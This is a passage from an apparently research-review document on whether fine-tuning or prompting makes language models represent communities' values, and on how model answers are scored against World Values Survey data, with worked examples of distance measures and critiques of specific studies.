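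Graham and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning, by putting five of the training examples in its instructions and asking it the same questions. Its answers moved in the same direction, but much less. This fits the idea of a cue quite well. The model already associated free-market economics with a whole set of other opinions, five examples were enough to bring out that association, and fine-tuning made it stronger.

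Fine-tuning on musical taste alone also changed a model's political answers. Graham and colleagues trained a model on 100 answers that favoured country music and had no political content, then scored its replies to leading questions about hard-right views from 0 (nothing extreme) to 1. The model scored 0.09 before fine-tuning and 0.65 after. A developer who fine-tuned a model on a rural community's posts about music might therefore also give it a full set of political opinions. These would be accurate only to the extent that GPT-4.1's picture of country music fans is accurate.

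Some of the change did not follow the political leaning of the texts, though. On questions probing hard-left views, the untuned model scored 0.11, the left-leaning economics model 0.37, and the right-leaning one 0.31. Fine-tuning apparently also made the models more likely to agree with leading questions, whether left-wing or right-wing.

Using a small adapter doesn't confine the change to the subject of the training text. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models to give unsafe or flattering answers on one subject and measured how often the same trait appeared on others. The two rates followed roughly the same line across models:

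Φ⁻¹(rate on the new subject) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate on the trained subject)

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. (The α here is the line's intercept, unrelated to the one in LoRA.) A larger β means more of the trait carries over as training strengthens it. In one Qwen model, LoRA gave nearly the same β as training all the parameters, whatever the rank. The choice of layers to train mattered more. When the training subject was medical advice and the new one was home repairs, β was 0.63 for training the first three layers and 0.37 for the last three. Flattery carried over almost completely either way. None of these experiments involved a community's values, but they suggest that spread beyond the training subject is a regular effect of fine-tuning.

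Training a model on a cue associated with a group doesn't always give it the views one would expect of that group. Terry trained one copy of a Qwen model to name teams from the American South as its favourites and another to name teams from the coastal states, with just under 100 examples each. He expected the Southern copy to become more conservative and the coastal copy more liberal. Both changed a good deal, but mostly in the same ways. Both expressed more support for the right to bear arms than the untuned model did, and both often rated their support for the immigration agency ICE at 0 out of 9, where the untuned model gave 5. Terry suggests that the training may just have taught the models to state opinions, or made them less coherent. If he had trained only the Southern copy and asked only about guns, the result would have looked like clear evidence of Southern values.

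### Two systems built from communities' texts

Researchers were fine-tuning models to represent communities before they knew much about these effects. For *CommunityLM*, Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues (2022) identified committed Republicans and Democrats by the politicians they followed on Twitter, then trained a copy of the small model GPT-2 on about 4.8 million tweets from each side. To get a side's view of Joe Biden, for example, they had its model complete "Joe Biden is the" 1,000 times and averaged the sentiment of the completions.

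Jiang and colleagues checked their fine-tuned models against a national survey in which Republicans and Democrats had rated 30 people and groups, such as Barack Obama, labour unions and big business. The models had to predict which party rated each one more warmly. With the best of four phrasings, they got 97.3% right, averaged over five runs; with the worst, they got under 85%. Two simpler methods got 93.3%: searching the tweets for the name and averaging their sentiment, and prompting the untuned GPT-3 with "As a Democrat, I think" or "As a Republican, I think". Jiang and colleagues deserve credit for including both comparisons, which many later papers leave out. With only 30 items, the fine-tuned models' advantage over the simpler methods, even with the best phrasing, is about one item.

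The test was also lenient. It measured only which party was warmer, not how warm, so a pair of models that greatly exaggerated both sides could have scored perfectly. Between 65% and 70% of the tweets the models produced with the best phrasing were already in the training data. To that extent, the system was searching the corpus, which may be useful but reveals little about what Republicans would think of something they hadn't tweeted about. *Geospatial AI, Dataverse Metadata, and the Study of Place-Based Government* (2026) still presents the system as a scalable instrument for measuring how partisan worldviews vary from place to place, but the 30 national items didn't test that use.

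In *Modular Pluralism*, Feng, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) made six community models from the same 7-billion-parameter model by training LoRA adapters on left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news and Reddit posts. When a user asks a question, each community model writes a comment. A larger model then summarises all the comments, picks the one that best fits a requested viewpoint, or answers once per comment and averages the results to estimate how opinion divides.

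The combined system generally did better than the larger model alone. On a collection of international survey questions, the distance between its answers and people's fell most for the United States, by 26%, and least for Nigeria, by 9%. For one of the models, the system was further from Nigerian answers than the model alone. Because the news and posts were mostly American, this pattern suggests that their content mattered. Adding a seventh community model trained on descriptions of African or Asian customs brought the system 5% to 7% closer to countries in that region, without making it worse elsewhere. This improvement is modest, but it's the right sort of evidence because it was specific to the region the added text described.

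But Feng and colleagues mostly tested the whole system, and a good score there doesn't show that the right-leaning Reddit model resembles right-leaning Reddit users. About a third of the sentences in the final answers contained something that no community model had supplied. The prompted alternative was also rather weak, because the prompt was a generic request to reflect diverse values.

In *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare*, Zhong, Shetty and colleagues (2025) tested the system of six community models on medical dilemmas and counted how many of the relevant values its answers mentioned. It did worse than the plain, untuned model for six of the seven models they tried. They then replaced the community models with personas that a language model makes up for each case, such as a "Public Health Steward" concerned with collective wellbeing. On the original system's own test cases, the personas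 raised the coverage of values from 22% to 30% and came closer to human opinion. Newer and stronger models wrote the personas and their comments, which may explain part of the improvement. Even so, anyone who trains community models now has to show what they add beyond well-written persona descriptions.

### Ten cultures and ten adapters

Adilazuarda and colleagues tested whether an adapter trained for one culture is specific to that culture. They covered ten cultures, each defined by a language and one or two countries: Arabic, Bengali, Chinese, English (the United States), German, Greek, Korean, Portuguese (Brazil), Spanish (Argentina and Mexico) and Turkish. They trained an adapter on each culture's answers to the World Values Survey, then ran every adapter on every culture's test, which mostly involved judging whether posts in that culture's language were offensive. If the adapters carry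 distinct values, each should do best on its own culture's test.

Their measure of this, called C-DIST, takes each adapter's score on its own culture's test, divides it by the best score that any adapter got on that test, and averages the results:

C-DIST = (1/n) × Σ Mᵢᵢ / maxⱼ Mⱼᵢ

M is the table of scores and n the number of cultures. Here is an invented example with two:

| | Greek test | Korean test |
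|---|---|---|
| Greek adapter | 40 | 30 |
| Korean adapter | 50 | 60 |

On the Greek test, the Greek adapter scores 40 and the best adapter scores 50, a ratio of 0.8. On the Korean test, the Korean adapter is the best, so its ratio is 1. C-DIST is the average, 0.9, even though a Greek speaker would be better off with the Korean adapter. If the two adapters were identical, they would tie on both tests and C-DIST would be 1. A high value therefore means that the matching adapters score close to the best, not that the adapters differ.

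For the version of Llama-3.1-8B that its developer had trained to follow instructions, C-DIST was 0.76 with survey data alone. The Spanish adapter was best on eight of the ten tests, including the Arabic and German ones. Adilazuarda and colleagues then added NormAd, a collection of short stories about etiquette, each with a question about whether somebody's behaviour was acceptable in a given country. C-DIST rose to 0.89, and they conclude that such stories help keep cultures distinct.

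The full tables of scores make that conclusion look weaker. Averaging the 90 cells in which an adapter meets some other culture's test shows how well a *mismatched* adapter does on the same scale:

| Training data | Own culture's test (C-DIST) | Other cultures' tests | Tests on which the matching adapter is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey answers | 0.76 | 0.72 | 2 of 10 |
| Survey answers and NormAd | 0.89 | 0.81 | 1 of 10 |

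For the second row, two columns of the printed table needed rescaling because their best entry is below 1. Matching adapters have an advantage over mismatched ones, and the stories roughly doubled it, from 0.04 to 0.08. But about two thirds of the rise in C-DIST also appears in the mismatched cells, where it can't be due to distinctness, and the matching adapter was the best on fewer tests than before. Some cultures had very little training data, with just 27 stories for the Korean adapter.

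Some of the gains may come from a drop in invalid answers. Before fine-tuning, 21% of this Llama model's answers on the offensiveness tests were invalid because it repeated the question, trailed off or wrote nonsense. After training on survey data, 11% were invalid. A valid answer has a chance of being correct whatever values the model has. Adilazuarda and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign that the training improved instruction following in general, and not necessarily the understanding of cultural values.

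Other results in the paper support their reading. All three instruction-tuned models did slightly worse on average after training on survey data than when they were only prompted. Llama's F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, fell from 30.0 to 28.0. A single adapter trained on all ten cultures scored 34.6, better than the ten separate ones. More practice at answering might well help a model judge what offends Koreans, but it's hard to see why blending ten sets of values would. The choice of tests is also part of the problem, because the Arabic, Chinese and Turkish tests include spam detection, which hardly depends on anybody's values.

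### The same Sri Lankan data in different models

Muthugala, Supryadi and colleagues (2026), in *LKValues*, had far more data for a single country. They surveyed 205 volunteers in Sri Lanka and kept the 40 values that a majority endorsed, including hospitality, modesty and environmentalism. They produced about 150,000 short scenarios from Sri Lankan news reports, each with an explanation of how it supported one of these values, in English and in Sinhala, the country's main language. They fine-tuned three models for one pass over 120,000 of the scenarios and 50,000 general exercises in Sinhala. For each of 1,000 test items, the models had to say which of two statements was justifiable, or whether both or neither were.

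The Qwen models improved and Aya-Expanse got worse:

| Model and method | Correct, before → after | Invalid, before → after | Correct among valid answers, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, all parameters | 61% → 86% | 18% → 0% | 75% → 86% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, LoRA | 61% → 79% | 18% → 1% | 75% → 80% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, LoRA | 65% → 74% | 14% → 1% | 75% → 74% |
| Aya-Expanse-8B, LoRA | 73% → 57% | 0% → 0% | 73% → 57% |

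The last column isn't in the paper but is calculated from the other two, assuming that invalid answers were counted as wrong. By this calculation, the larger Qwen model's whole improvement came from giving more valid answers, and the share of those answers that were correct didn't change. Most of the smaller model's improvement with LoRA also came from giving more valid answers. Only training all the parameters substantially increased the share of valid answers that were correct.

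Language accounts for a good deal as well. With LoRA, the smaller Qwen model went from 49% to 84% correct in Sinhala, but only from 73% to 74% in English. If the training had given it Sri Lankan values, one would expect some of them to show in English too. The 50,000 general exercises may have done much of the work by improving its Sinhala, and the main results don't include a model trained on those alone. (Training all the parameters did raise the English score, to 93%, so this can't be the whole story.)

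Aya-Expanse lost 16 points. It had almost no invalid answers to begin with, so it had little to gain from reducing them. Muthugala and colleagues don't conclude that the data was bad for it. They suspect that it needed longer training or examples in the format of the test, and they note that it was the best of the tuned models at writing explanations in English, the task it was trained on. They may be right, but "fine-tuned on Sri Lankan values" still describes what a developer did and not what the model is now like, since the same data and method gave opposite results in different models.

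An untuned general model, Gemma-4-31B, scored 95% on the same test, higher than any of the models trained for it. Muthugala and colleagues acknowledge that many of the 40 values overlap with widely shared human ones. Asking for a Sri Lankan judgment rather than a universal one also made little difference to the answers. A model could therefore do very well on this test without representing Sri Lanka in particular.

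### The comparisons that a claim needs

Each of these failures suggests a comparison that would have exposed it. Imagine a developer who fine-tunes a model on the newsletters of Polish Catholic parishes and reports that its answers now match those of Polish Catholics with a score of 63 out of 100. Suppose that further tests give these results:

| Model | Match with Polish Catholics |
|---|---|
| Untuned | 50 |
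| Untuned, told to answer as a Polish Catholic | 60 |
| Tuned on Finnish Lutheran newsletters | 61 |
| Tuned on Polish Catholic newsletters | 63 |

The fine-tuned model's score of 63 has to be compared with the untuned model's score on the same questions in the same format. Here the gain is 13 points. The developer should also report invalid answers separately for both models, because otherwise a model that has only learned to give valid answers looks as if it has learned values.

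A prompted baseline, in which the untuned model is given a description of the group, shows how much of the gain was available without training, in this case 10 of the 13 points. A one-sentence description is minimal, and a page written by someone who knows the group would be a fairer comparison. Developers should run this baseline on the same model they fine-tuned, because models respond to such prompts very differently. In *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025), a prompt to answer as someone from Japan cut the distance between DeepSeek V3.1's survey answers and Japanese ones from 252 to 98. The equivalent prompt barely changed the distance for GPT-5, from 255 to about 253.

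The Lutheran model controls for the effects of fine-tuning on any group's parish newsletters, such as practice at the format, a churchy tone, and a greater readiness to give opinions. The other group's texts should be of the same genre and roughly the same length, and the training settings should be identical. With this control, only 2 of the 13 points are specific to the Polish Catholic texts. A difference that small could easily be chance, so the developer would also have to train each model several times to see how much the scores vary. Terry's coastal model provided the same kind of comparison, and the result overturned his hypothesis.

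It also helps to score both tuned models against both groups, as Adilazuarda and colleagues did with ten groups, because a model can score high against a single group by accident. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that answered 7 on a ten-point question for nearly all of 63 personas. This was close to the averages for the United States (6.7) and Slovakia (6.4) but far from the average for China (2.8), so a comparison with Slovakia alone might have made the model look accurate.

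Finally, the developer can remove every document about some topics from the corpus before training, then test the model on those topics. If the model matches the group only on topics that stayed in the corpus, it may be repeating what it read, as the partisan tweet models largely did. Such a result would not support a claim that the model reasons as the tradition does.

However, a model can also score well on held-out topics if the texts only cue the picture of the group it already had. The economics answers in Graham and colleagues' experiment shifted the model's answers on a range of topics that they never mentioned. Where the existing picture is right, developers can't tell from a good score whether the model learned the group's opinions from the texts. Topics on which the picture is wrong are more informative, and developers can find them with the prompted baseline. For example, if a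 model told to answer as an American Catholic says that the church should keep forbidding contraception, it disagrees with 84% of American Catholics. A developer could remove discussion of contraception from a corpus of American Catholics' posts, fine-tune on the rest, and see whether the answer moves towards the members' view or further towards the stereotype.

Movement towards the cliché would be strong evidence of a cue. A lack of movement would be harder to interpret, because the remaining posts may not contain enough information to infer what their writers think about the pill.

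## Comparing a model's answers with survey data

To compare a model's answers with those of a group such as Polish Catholics, a developer needs data on how the group's members answer the same questions. Researchers most often use the World Values Survey (WVS), because national teams ask people in dozens of countries largely the same questions and the data are free for non-commercial use.

### How the World Values Survey works

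The political scientist Ronald Inglehart started the World Values Survey (WVS) in 1981 as an outgrowth of the European Values Study, and its organisers aim to repeat it about every five years. For wave 7, the WVS defines its target population as people aged 18 or over who have lived in a private household in the country for the past six months, whatever their citizenship or language. Each team draws a random sample that should be equivalent to at least 1,200 independently chosen people, or 1,000 in countries with fewer than two million inhabitants and 1,500 in very large and diverse ones. These samples are large enough to estimate a national average but too small to represent a small tradition, since a religious minority of 2% would supply only about 24 of 1,200 respondents.

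In most countries, World Values Survey interviewers visit respondents and read the questions aloud, though US respondents answered wave 7 online or by telephone. The survey's master questionnaire instructs interviewers to read every question exactly as written, in the given order, without explaining it. They record "don't know" only if the respondent volunteers it.

The questions come in several formats. Respondents rate how important family, politics or religion is in their lives on a four-point scale. They say how strongly they agree that having children is a duty towards society, and they answer other questions on a scale from 1 to 10. They choose up to five from a list of eleven qualities children could learn at home, such as obedience and imagination. They also say which of nine groups, including heavy drinkers and people of a different religion, they would not like as neighbours.

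Wave 7 ran from 2017 to 2022, and a final update in April 2024 added India and Uzbekistan, according to the European Values Study's *new dataset versions*. Wave 8 began in January 2024 with Canada and Thailand, and more than 80 countries are planned, according to a call for researchers (World Values Survey, 2025). The organisers planned fieldwork through 2026, and interviews for the European partner survey began only in December 2025, according to the European Values Study's *Survey 2026*. Researchers testing models in 2026 therefore still use wave 7. Its American interviews took place between 28 April and 31 May 2017, according to the survey catalogue IHSN, so a model whose answers reflect more recent American opinion could score lower.

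The Inglehart-Welzel map uses WVS data to place each country on two axes. The World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) calls them traditional versus secular-rational values and survival versus self-expression values. The first axis mostly concerns the importance of religion and deference to authority. For the second, *The interplay of migration and cultural similarity between countries* describes survival values as putting economic and physical security first, and self-expression values as giving priority to the environment, equality and a say in decisions. The axes come from factor analysis, which looks for a few dimensions behind many correlated answers. They explain more than 70% of the variation between countries on ten indicators, according to KTH, a technical university in Stockholm.

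Researchers have also placed language models on the map, but a model's position is a poor test of whether it represents a population. Each country's point is an average, and the 70% refers to differences between countries, not between the people in them. A model could land exactly on Poland's point by giving the average Polish answer every time, without reproducing any of the disagreement among Poles.

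### From a questionnaire to a score

Two question sets published in 2023 set the pattern for comparing models with survey respondents. For OpinionQA, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues took 1,498 questions from Pew surveys and compared nine models' answers with those of American demographic groups. For GlobalOpinionQA, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues combined questions from Pew and the World Values Survey (WVS) to compare models with people in many countries. Later studies follow roughly the same steps but make different choices at each step.

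The tester first chooses which survey questions to use, since many, such as those about one's health or trust in one's neighbourhood, make no sense for a program. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, left out questions about income, health and personal experience and kept 143. He also made some of the remaining questions less personal, for example by changing "your life" in the World Values Survey to "human life" when asking how important something is. This makes the model less likely to refuse, but it also means that the model and the survey respondents answer different questions. Someone may well consider politics important in human life but not in their own.

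Next comes the prompt, which may contain only the question or may also name a country or describe a person. The tester then has to get an answer out, and there are several ways to do it:

- Read off the probability that the model gives to each option.
- Use greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step and so gives one fixed answer.
- Use sampling, which draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, and repeat the question many times to see how the answers spread.
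- Ask the model to estimate what percentage of the group would choose each option.

These methods can give different results for the same model. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* reports Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto's finding that estimated percentages came closest to the human data. Models that could describe a group's opinions fairly well often failed to reproduce them when answering as individual members. So a model may correctly describe how Catholics divide on a question but still be a poor substitute for a sample of Catholics.

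Finally, the tester works out the share of people and the share of model answers for each option, usually leaving out people who said "don't know". The tester then computes how far apart the two sets of shares are, for which researchers use several measures.

The mean squared difference compares only averages. The tester rescales each question to run from 0 to 1, subtracts the average human answer from the model's average answer, squares the result, and averages over all the questions:

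MSD = (1/number of questions) × Σ (model average − human average)²

The Wasserstein distance is the least amount of moving that would turn one set of answers into the other. Moving 10% of the answers by two options costs as much as moving 20% by one. For N ordered options, it is the sum of the gaps between the two running totals, where P(k) is the share of people choosing option k or a lower one, and Q(k) the same for the model. Dividing by N − 1, the largest possible value, and subtracting from 1 gives a similarity:

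Wasserstein similarity = 1 − (1/(N − 1)) × Σ |P(k) − Q(k)|, for k from 1 to N − 1

The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each set of shares with the average of the two. If pₖ and qₖ are the shares of people and of model answers for option k, and mₖ is halfway between them, then

JSD = ½ Σ pₖ log₂(pₖ/mₖ) + ½ Σ qₖ log₂(qₖ/mₖ)

An option with a share of zero in one set adds nothing to that set's sum. The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) is 0 when the two sets of shares are identical and 1 when they have no option in common, so researchers can report 1 − JSD as a similarity.

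### One polarised question, three verdicts

Suppose that a country is bitterly divided over a statement, and that a model only ever gives the two moderate answers:

| | Strongly agree (1) | Agree (2) | Disagree (3) | Strongly disagree (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 10% | 10% | 40% |
| Model | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Running total, people | 40% | 50% | 60% | 100% |
| Running total, model | 0% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

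Both averages are 2.5, so the mean squared difference is zero and the model appears to match the survey perfectly. The gaps between the running totals are 0.4, 0 and 0.4, which add up to 0.8. Dividing by 3 gives a distance of 0.27 and a Wasserstein similarity of about 0.73. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.61, which gives a similarity of 0.39.

The scores differ because each one measures a different kind of error. An average ignores spread, so the two extremes cancel out. The Wasserstein distance accounts for spread, but 80% of the people are only one step away from where the model put them, out of a possible three. The Jensen-Shannon divergence ignores the order of the options. It depends on how easily someone could tell from an answer whether it came from a person or the model, which is quite easy here because every "strongly" came from a person. If the four options were political parties,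 with no order among them, the divergence would be the same, but the Wasserstein distance would be meaningless.

For an ordered question, the Wasserstein measure is usually the better choice, because it treats confusing "agree" with "strongly agree" as a smaller mistake than confusing "agree" with "strongly disagree". But its score of 0.73 seems rather high for a model that never gives the answers of four fifths of the population. The exact formula also matters, because some researchers subtract the square root of the divergence, called the Jensen-Shannon distance, from 1, which would turn 0.39 into 0.22. Libovický's overview of the field calls GlobalOpinionQA's measure a divergence in one place and a distance in another.

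### What counts as close

A similarity of 0.73 means little without a baseline. A program that picked one of the four options at random would have a Wasserstein similarity of 0.90 on the polarised question, much higher than the moderate model's. Random answers would score lower on a question where people mostly agree, so a tester should compute this baseline for the questions used.

A model's distance from a population is easier to interpret alongside the distances between human populations. On Libovický's questions, the mean squared difference from Americans is 0.009 for Britons, 0.016 for Germans, 0.043 for Chinese and 0.046 for Iranians. A model that is 0.03 from Americans is therefore further from them than Germans are but closer than Iranians are. For a tradition within a country, the equivalent would be its distance from neighbouring groups. A developer with a model of Polish Catholics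 would want to know how far Polish Catholics are from Slovak Catholics and from Poles with no religion.

Even a perfect model would not score zero, because a survey reaches only some members of the group. To see how much difference chance makes, a tester can randomly split the human respondents into two halves and measure the distance between them. If the distance is the mean squared difference and answers are on a scale from 0 to 1, the average of each half has a variance of at most 0.25/(n/2), where n is the total number of respondents. The variances of the two halves add up, so the expected squared difference is at most 1/n. With 1,200 respondents, this limit is about 0.0008, less than a tenth of the distance between Americans and Britons. With ten respondents, it is 0.1, more than twice the distance between Americans and Iranians.

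Small groups are common in this work because researchers often divide countries by age, sex and schooling. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* kept any persona with at least ten matching people in the WVS. It estimated the uncertainty by resampling those people 1,000 times and computing the Wasserstein distance between their answers and the model's each time. For the smallest groups, 95% of the results fell within a range about 0.30 wide, on a scale from 0 to 1. For groups of more than 300, the range was under 0.05 wide.

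### Whether answers go together as they do in people

All these measures score each question separately, so a model can do well on every question and still combine the answers in ways that real people don't. Suppose half of a population wants religion to have a stronger role in society, and exactly the same people think mothers of young children should stay at home. A model that answered yes to each question half the time, independently, would score perfectly on both, but half of its simulated respondents would hold a combination of views that nobody in the population holds. This matters especially for claims about a value tradition, because a tradition is partly defined by which views go together.

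Libovický designed a measure to catch this. He asked four models (LLaMA 3 8B, Mistral 7B, EuroLLM 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B) his 143 questions in English, German and Czech, and compared their answers with those of people in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, Czechia, Iran and China. Each model answered the whole questionnaire in a single conversation, and he treated each conversation as one respondent. He varied whether the models gave only a number or first wrote out their reasons, and whether he used greedy decoding or sampling.

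These choices changed the results a great deal. For questions in English, the mean squared differences from American averages were:

| Model | Number only, greedy | Number only, sampled | Reasons first, greedy | Reasons first, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 | 0.098 | 0.073 | 0.088 | 0.059 |
| Mistral | 0.094 | 0.041 | 0.188 | 0.022 |
| EuroLLM | 0.165 | 0.059 | 0.130 | 0.125 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.082 | 0.074 | 0.199 | 0.062 |

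When Mistral gave its reasons before its answer and used greedy decoding, its answers were about four times as far from Americans' answers as Iranians' answers are. With sampling and the same prompt, the distance fell within the range of differences between Western countries. A tester could have reported either figure as "Mistral's alignment with the United States".

Sampling brought every model closer to the American averages, partly for arithmetic reasons. If people divide evenly on a yes-or-no question, their average is 0.5, which a mixture of answers can match but any single answer is off by 0.5. Having the models write out reasons first helped less reliably. With sampling, it helped three of the models but doubled EuroLLM's distance from the averages, and with greedy decoding it helped two and hurt two. Libovický recommends combining it with sampling, partly because this is closer to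 how people use chatbots, and taking at least 100 samples. Most of the earlier studies he reviewed had used between one and ten.

Asking questions in a country's own language didn't necessarily bring a model's answers closer to that country's survey averages. In a test that sampled Mistral's answers and had it give reasons before answering, its answers were 0.036 from the Czech averages when the questions were in Czech and 0.030 when they were in English.

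To see whether the answers went together as people's do, Libovický computed the correlation between every pair of questions, across respondents for the human data and across conversations for the models. A correlation near 1 means that those who answer high on one question also answer high on the other, and one near 0 means that the two are unrelated. This gives a table R of correlations for each population and each model. The self-correlation distance adds up the squared differences between two such tables and takes the square root:

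self-correlation distance = √ Σ (Rᵢⱼ of the model − Rᵢⱼ of the people)²

The published values must have been rescaled somehow, since 143 questions would give much larger numbers, but they are still comparable with one another. The distance between pairs of human populations ranged from 0.64 to 0.95.

Mistral, with sampling and reasons first, had the best score on American averages, 0.022, but its self-correlation distance from Americans was 1.62. Its correlations were much too strong. The size of its whole correlation table, computed like the distance but without subtracting anything, was 2.80, compared with 1.66 for Americans. One answer from a simulated respondent was therefore a better predictor of that respondent's other answers than it would be for a real American. If the sizes and distances share a scale, a model whose answers were entirely unrelated to each other would be at most 1.66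 from Americans, so Mistral's 1.62 is hardly better.

When Mistral gave only numbers, its averages were further off (0.041) but its self-correlation distance was smaller (1.17). The two measures had a correlation of −0.39 across all the models, languages and countries, so set-ups that did better on averages tended to do somewhat worse on how answers correlated with each other. A developer who chose a set-up for its average score alone could easily make the simulated people less realistic.

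Libovický concludes that all the models impose a more rigid pattern than exists in human populations. His tables support this for Mistral and EuroLLM but not so well for the others. LLaMA's correlations were weaker than Americans' when it gave only numbers (0.90) and about as strong when it gave reasons (1.70), so its distances of 1.26 and 1.29 must come largely from correlations between the wrong questions. A few of LLaMA's and Qwen's distances from China were between 0.89 and 0.94, which is within the human range. Asking the questions in a single conversation may also have made the answers more consistent, because a model giving its hundredth answer has the previous 99 in its context, while people surely remember their earlier answers less well.

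The models are also small by 2026 standards, and a larger one might do better. But the measure would work for any model, and it requires only the individual answers that the WVS already publishes.

### Country prompts and targeted training in 2026

Newer studies test much stronger models, but some use fewer samples. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) put 101 WVS questions to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. They covered 13 language-country pairs, such as Arabic in Jordan and Spanish in Mexico, and asked each question in four ways. One prompt contained only the question, in the local language. For Jordan, the other three added "I am from Jordan", "Answer as if you are from Jordan", or "How do you think someone from Jordan would answer?"

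Their main score is the distance between a model's plain English answer and the people's answers, minus the distance after the prompt. A positive number means that the prompt brought the model closer to the people:

| Model | Local language only | User's country | Answer as if from there | Predict someone's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
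| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Asking for a prediction worked best for every model except Claude, whose results hardly differed across the three country prompts. It may have worked despite its wording, since every prompt ended with an instruction to pick the option closest to "your view" if unsure. Gemini scored high but gave a usable answer to only 79% of the prediction prompts, compared with 97% for GPT-5.4.

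The improvements were small compared with how much the answers changed. GPT-5.4's predictions differed from its plain English answers by 0.261 on average, but were only 0.073 closer to survey respondents' answers. The improvements were largest on religion and, for several models, in Jordan. Trust in institutions was much harder to predict, and GPT-5.4 did not predict the unusually high trust that Chinese respondents express. For Britain, Canada and the United States, GPT-5.4's predictions were only 0.010 to 0.025 closer, and Qwen's got worse. Wedgwood and colleagues suggest that models handle large, well-known contrasts between countries better than fine distinctions.

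Wedgwood and colleagues collected 21,008 answers, one for each combination of model, prompt, country and question. A single answer can't match a divided population. On the polarised question above, even the best single answer would have a Wasserstein distance of 0.43 from the population's answers. GPT-5.4's remaining distance of 0.270 therefore includes some error that no single answer could remove. It is also impossible to compute a self-correlation distance from one answer per conversation.

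They also tested three smaller models built for particular languages, which are more like the national models that developers advertise. Jais, an Arabic model, moved further from Arab respondents when it had to predict their answers (−0.022), while all four general models moved closer (0.036 to 0.121). YandexGPT, for Russian, gained less than any of the general models, and Airavata, for Hindi, roughly tied with Claude. These results show that knowing a model's national origin is no substitute for comparing its answers with survey data. They don't show that training for a language is useless, because these models have far fewer parameters than the leading general ones.

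*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* tried to correct models by fine-tuning them on WVS answers. It tested them with one question, "How important is God in your life?", answered from 1 to 10 and asked 100 times of each of 63 personas from the United States, Slovakia and China. The five personas with the worst scores were all American for the Polish model Bielik and all Chinese for the Chinese model Qwen3-4B. Each model was then fine-tuned on the most common answers that people matching its five worst-scoring personas had given to about 200 other questions, none of them about religion.

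The changes in average Wasserstein distance, where a minus sign means closer to the people, were:

| Personas | Bielik, trained on Americans | Qwen, trained on Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| The five targeted | −17% | +14% |
| Other American | +6% | −14% |
| Slovak | −10% | +2% |
| Other Chinese | +50% | +28% |

The paper interprets Bielik's improvement on a question it had not trained on as a sign that it learned transferable cultural patterns. A simpler explanation is that Bielik's answers went up for nearly every persona, which is also how the paper explains the side effects. Higher answers are more accurate for Americans and Slovaks, who rate God's importance fairly high on average, but less accurate for the Chinese, who rate it low. After training, Bielik's five worst personas were all Chinese. The average harm across all 58 personas outside the target group was not statistically significant,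 because gains and losses in different countries cancelled out.

Qwen's result is harder to explain. It was trained on the answers of Chinese people, about half of whom gave God the lowest possible importance rating, yet its Chinese personas then rated God as even more important than before. The paper attributes this to Qwen's earlier training to give acceptable answers, but didn't test that explanation.

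Distances between countries give a scale for judging Bielik's success. The Wasserstein distance can't be smaller than the difference between two averages, so on this question Americans (average 6.7) and Chinese (2.8) are at least (6.7 − 2.8)/9 = 0.43 apart. After training, Bielik was still about 0.28 away from the Americans it had trained on, which is up to two thirds of the distance between the United States and China.

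## How far survey comparisons can be trusted

A distance such as Bielik's 0.28 from Americans is meaningful only if the model would give similar answers to a reworded question and the question measures people's values. Critics have challenged both assumptions. The first is easier to check, because a tester can ask a model the same question hundreds of times.

### The same question in a different form

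Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 180 GlobalOpinionQA questions with four ordered answers. They varied only whether the answers ran from "very important" to "not at all important" or the reverse, and whether the models replied with a number or the words of the answer. These changes often moved the models' answers by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. A tester who listed the options in the opposite order could have concluded that a model resembled a different country.

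They also tried a less direct test by having the models rate job application letters that GPT-4o had rewritten in contrasting tones, such as individualist and collectivist. Asking the models for reasons before they gave a rating had a large effect on preferences between long-term and short-term thinking (0.77 by their measure) and almost none on attitudes to hierarchy (0.015). Not every change they made was trivial, though. They expected a model to give the same ratings whether it answered as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach, but a manager and an applicant may reasonably want different things from a letter.

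Adding a neutral option to a survey can make a finding disappear. Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries above lives in others, using questions that allowed only two answers. When Khan and colleagues offered a five-point scale with "no preference" in the middle, GPT-4o chose the middle for every pair of countries. On a four-point scale without a middle option, it ranked the countries again. Neither result is clearly the true one, since a person who says "no preference" may also lean one way when pressed.

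Earlier work had found similar problems with forced choices. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) used a popular test of 62 political statements with no neutral answer. Ten of the twelve earlier studies that gave this test to models had told them to pick an option. Without that instruction, even the most compliant of ten models gave no usable answer to about a quarter of the statements, and three of the GPT models gave no usable answer to any of them.

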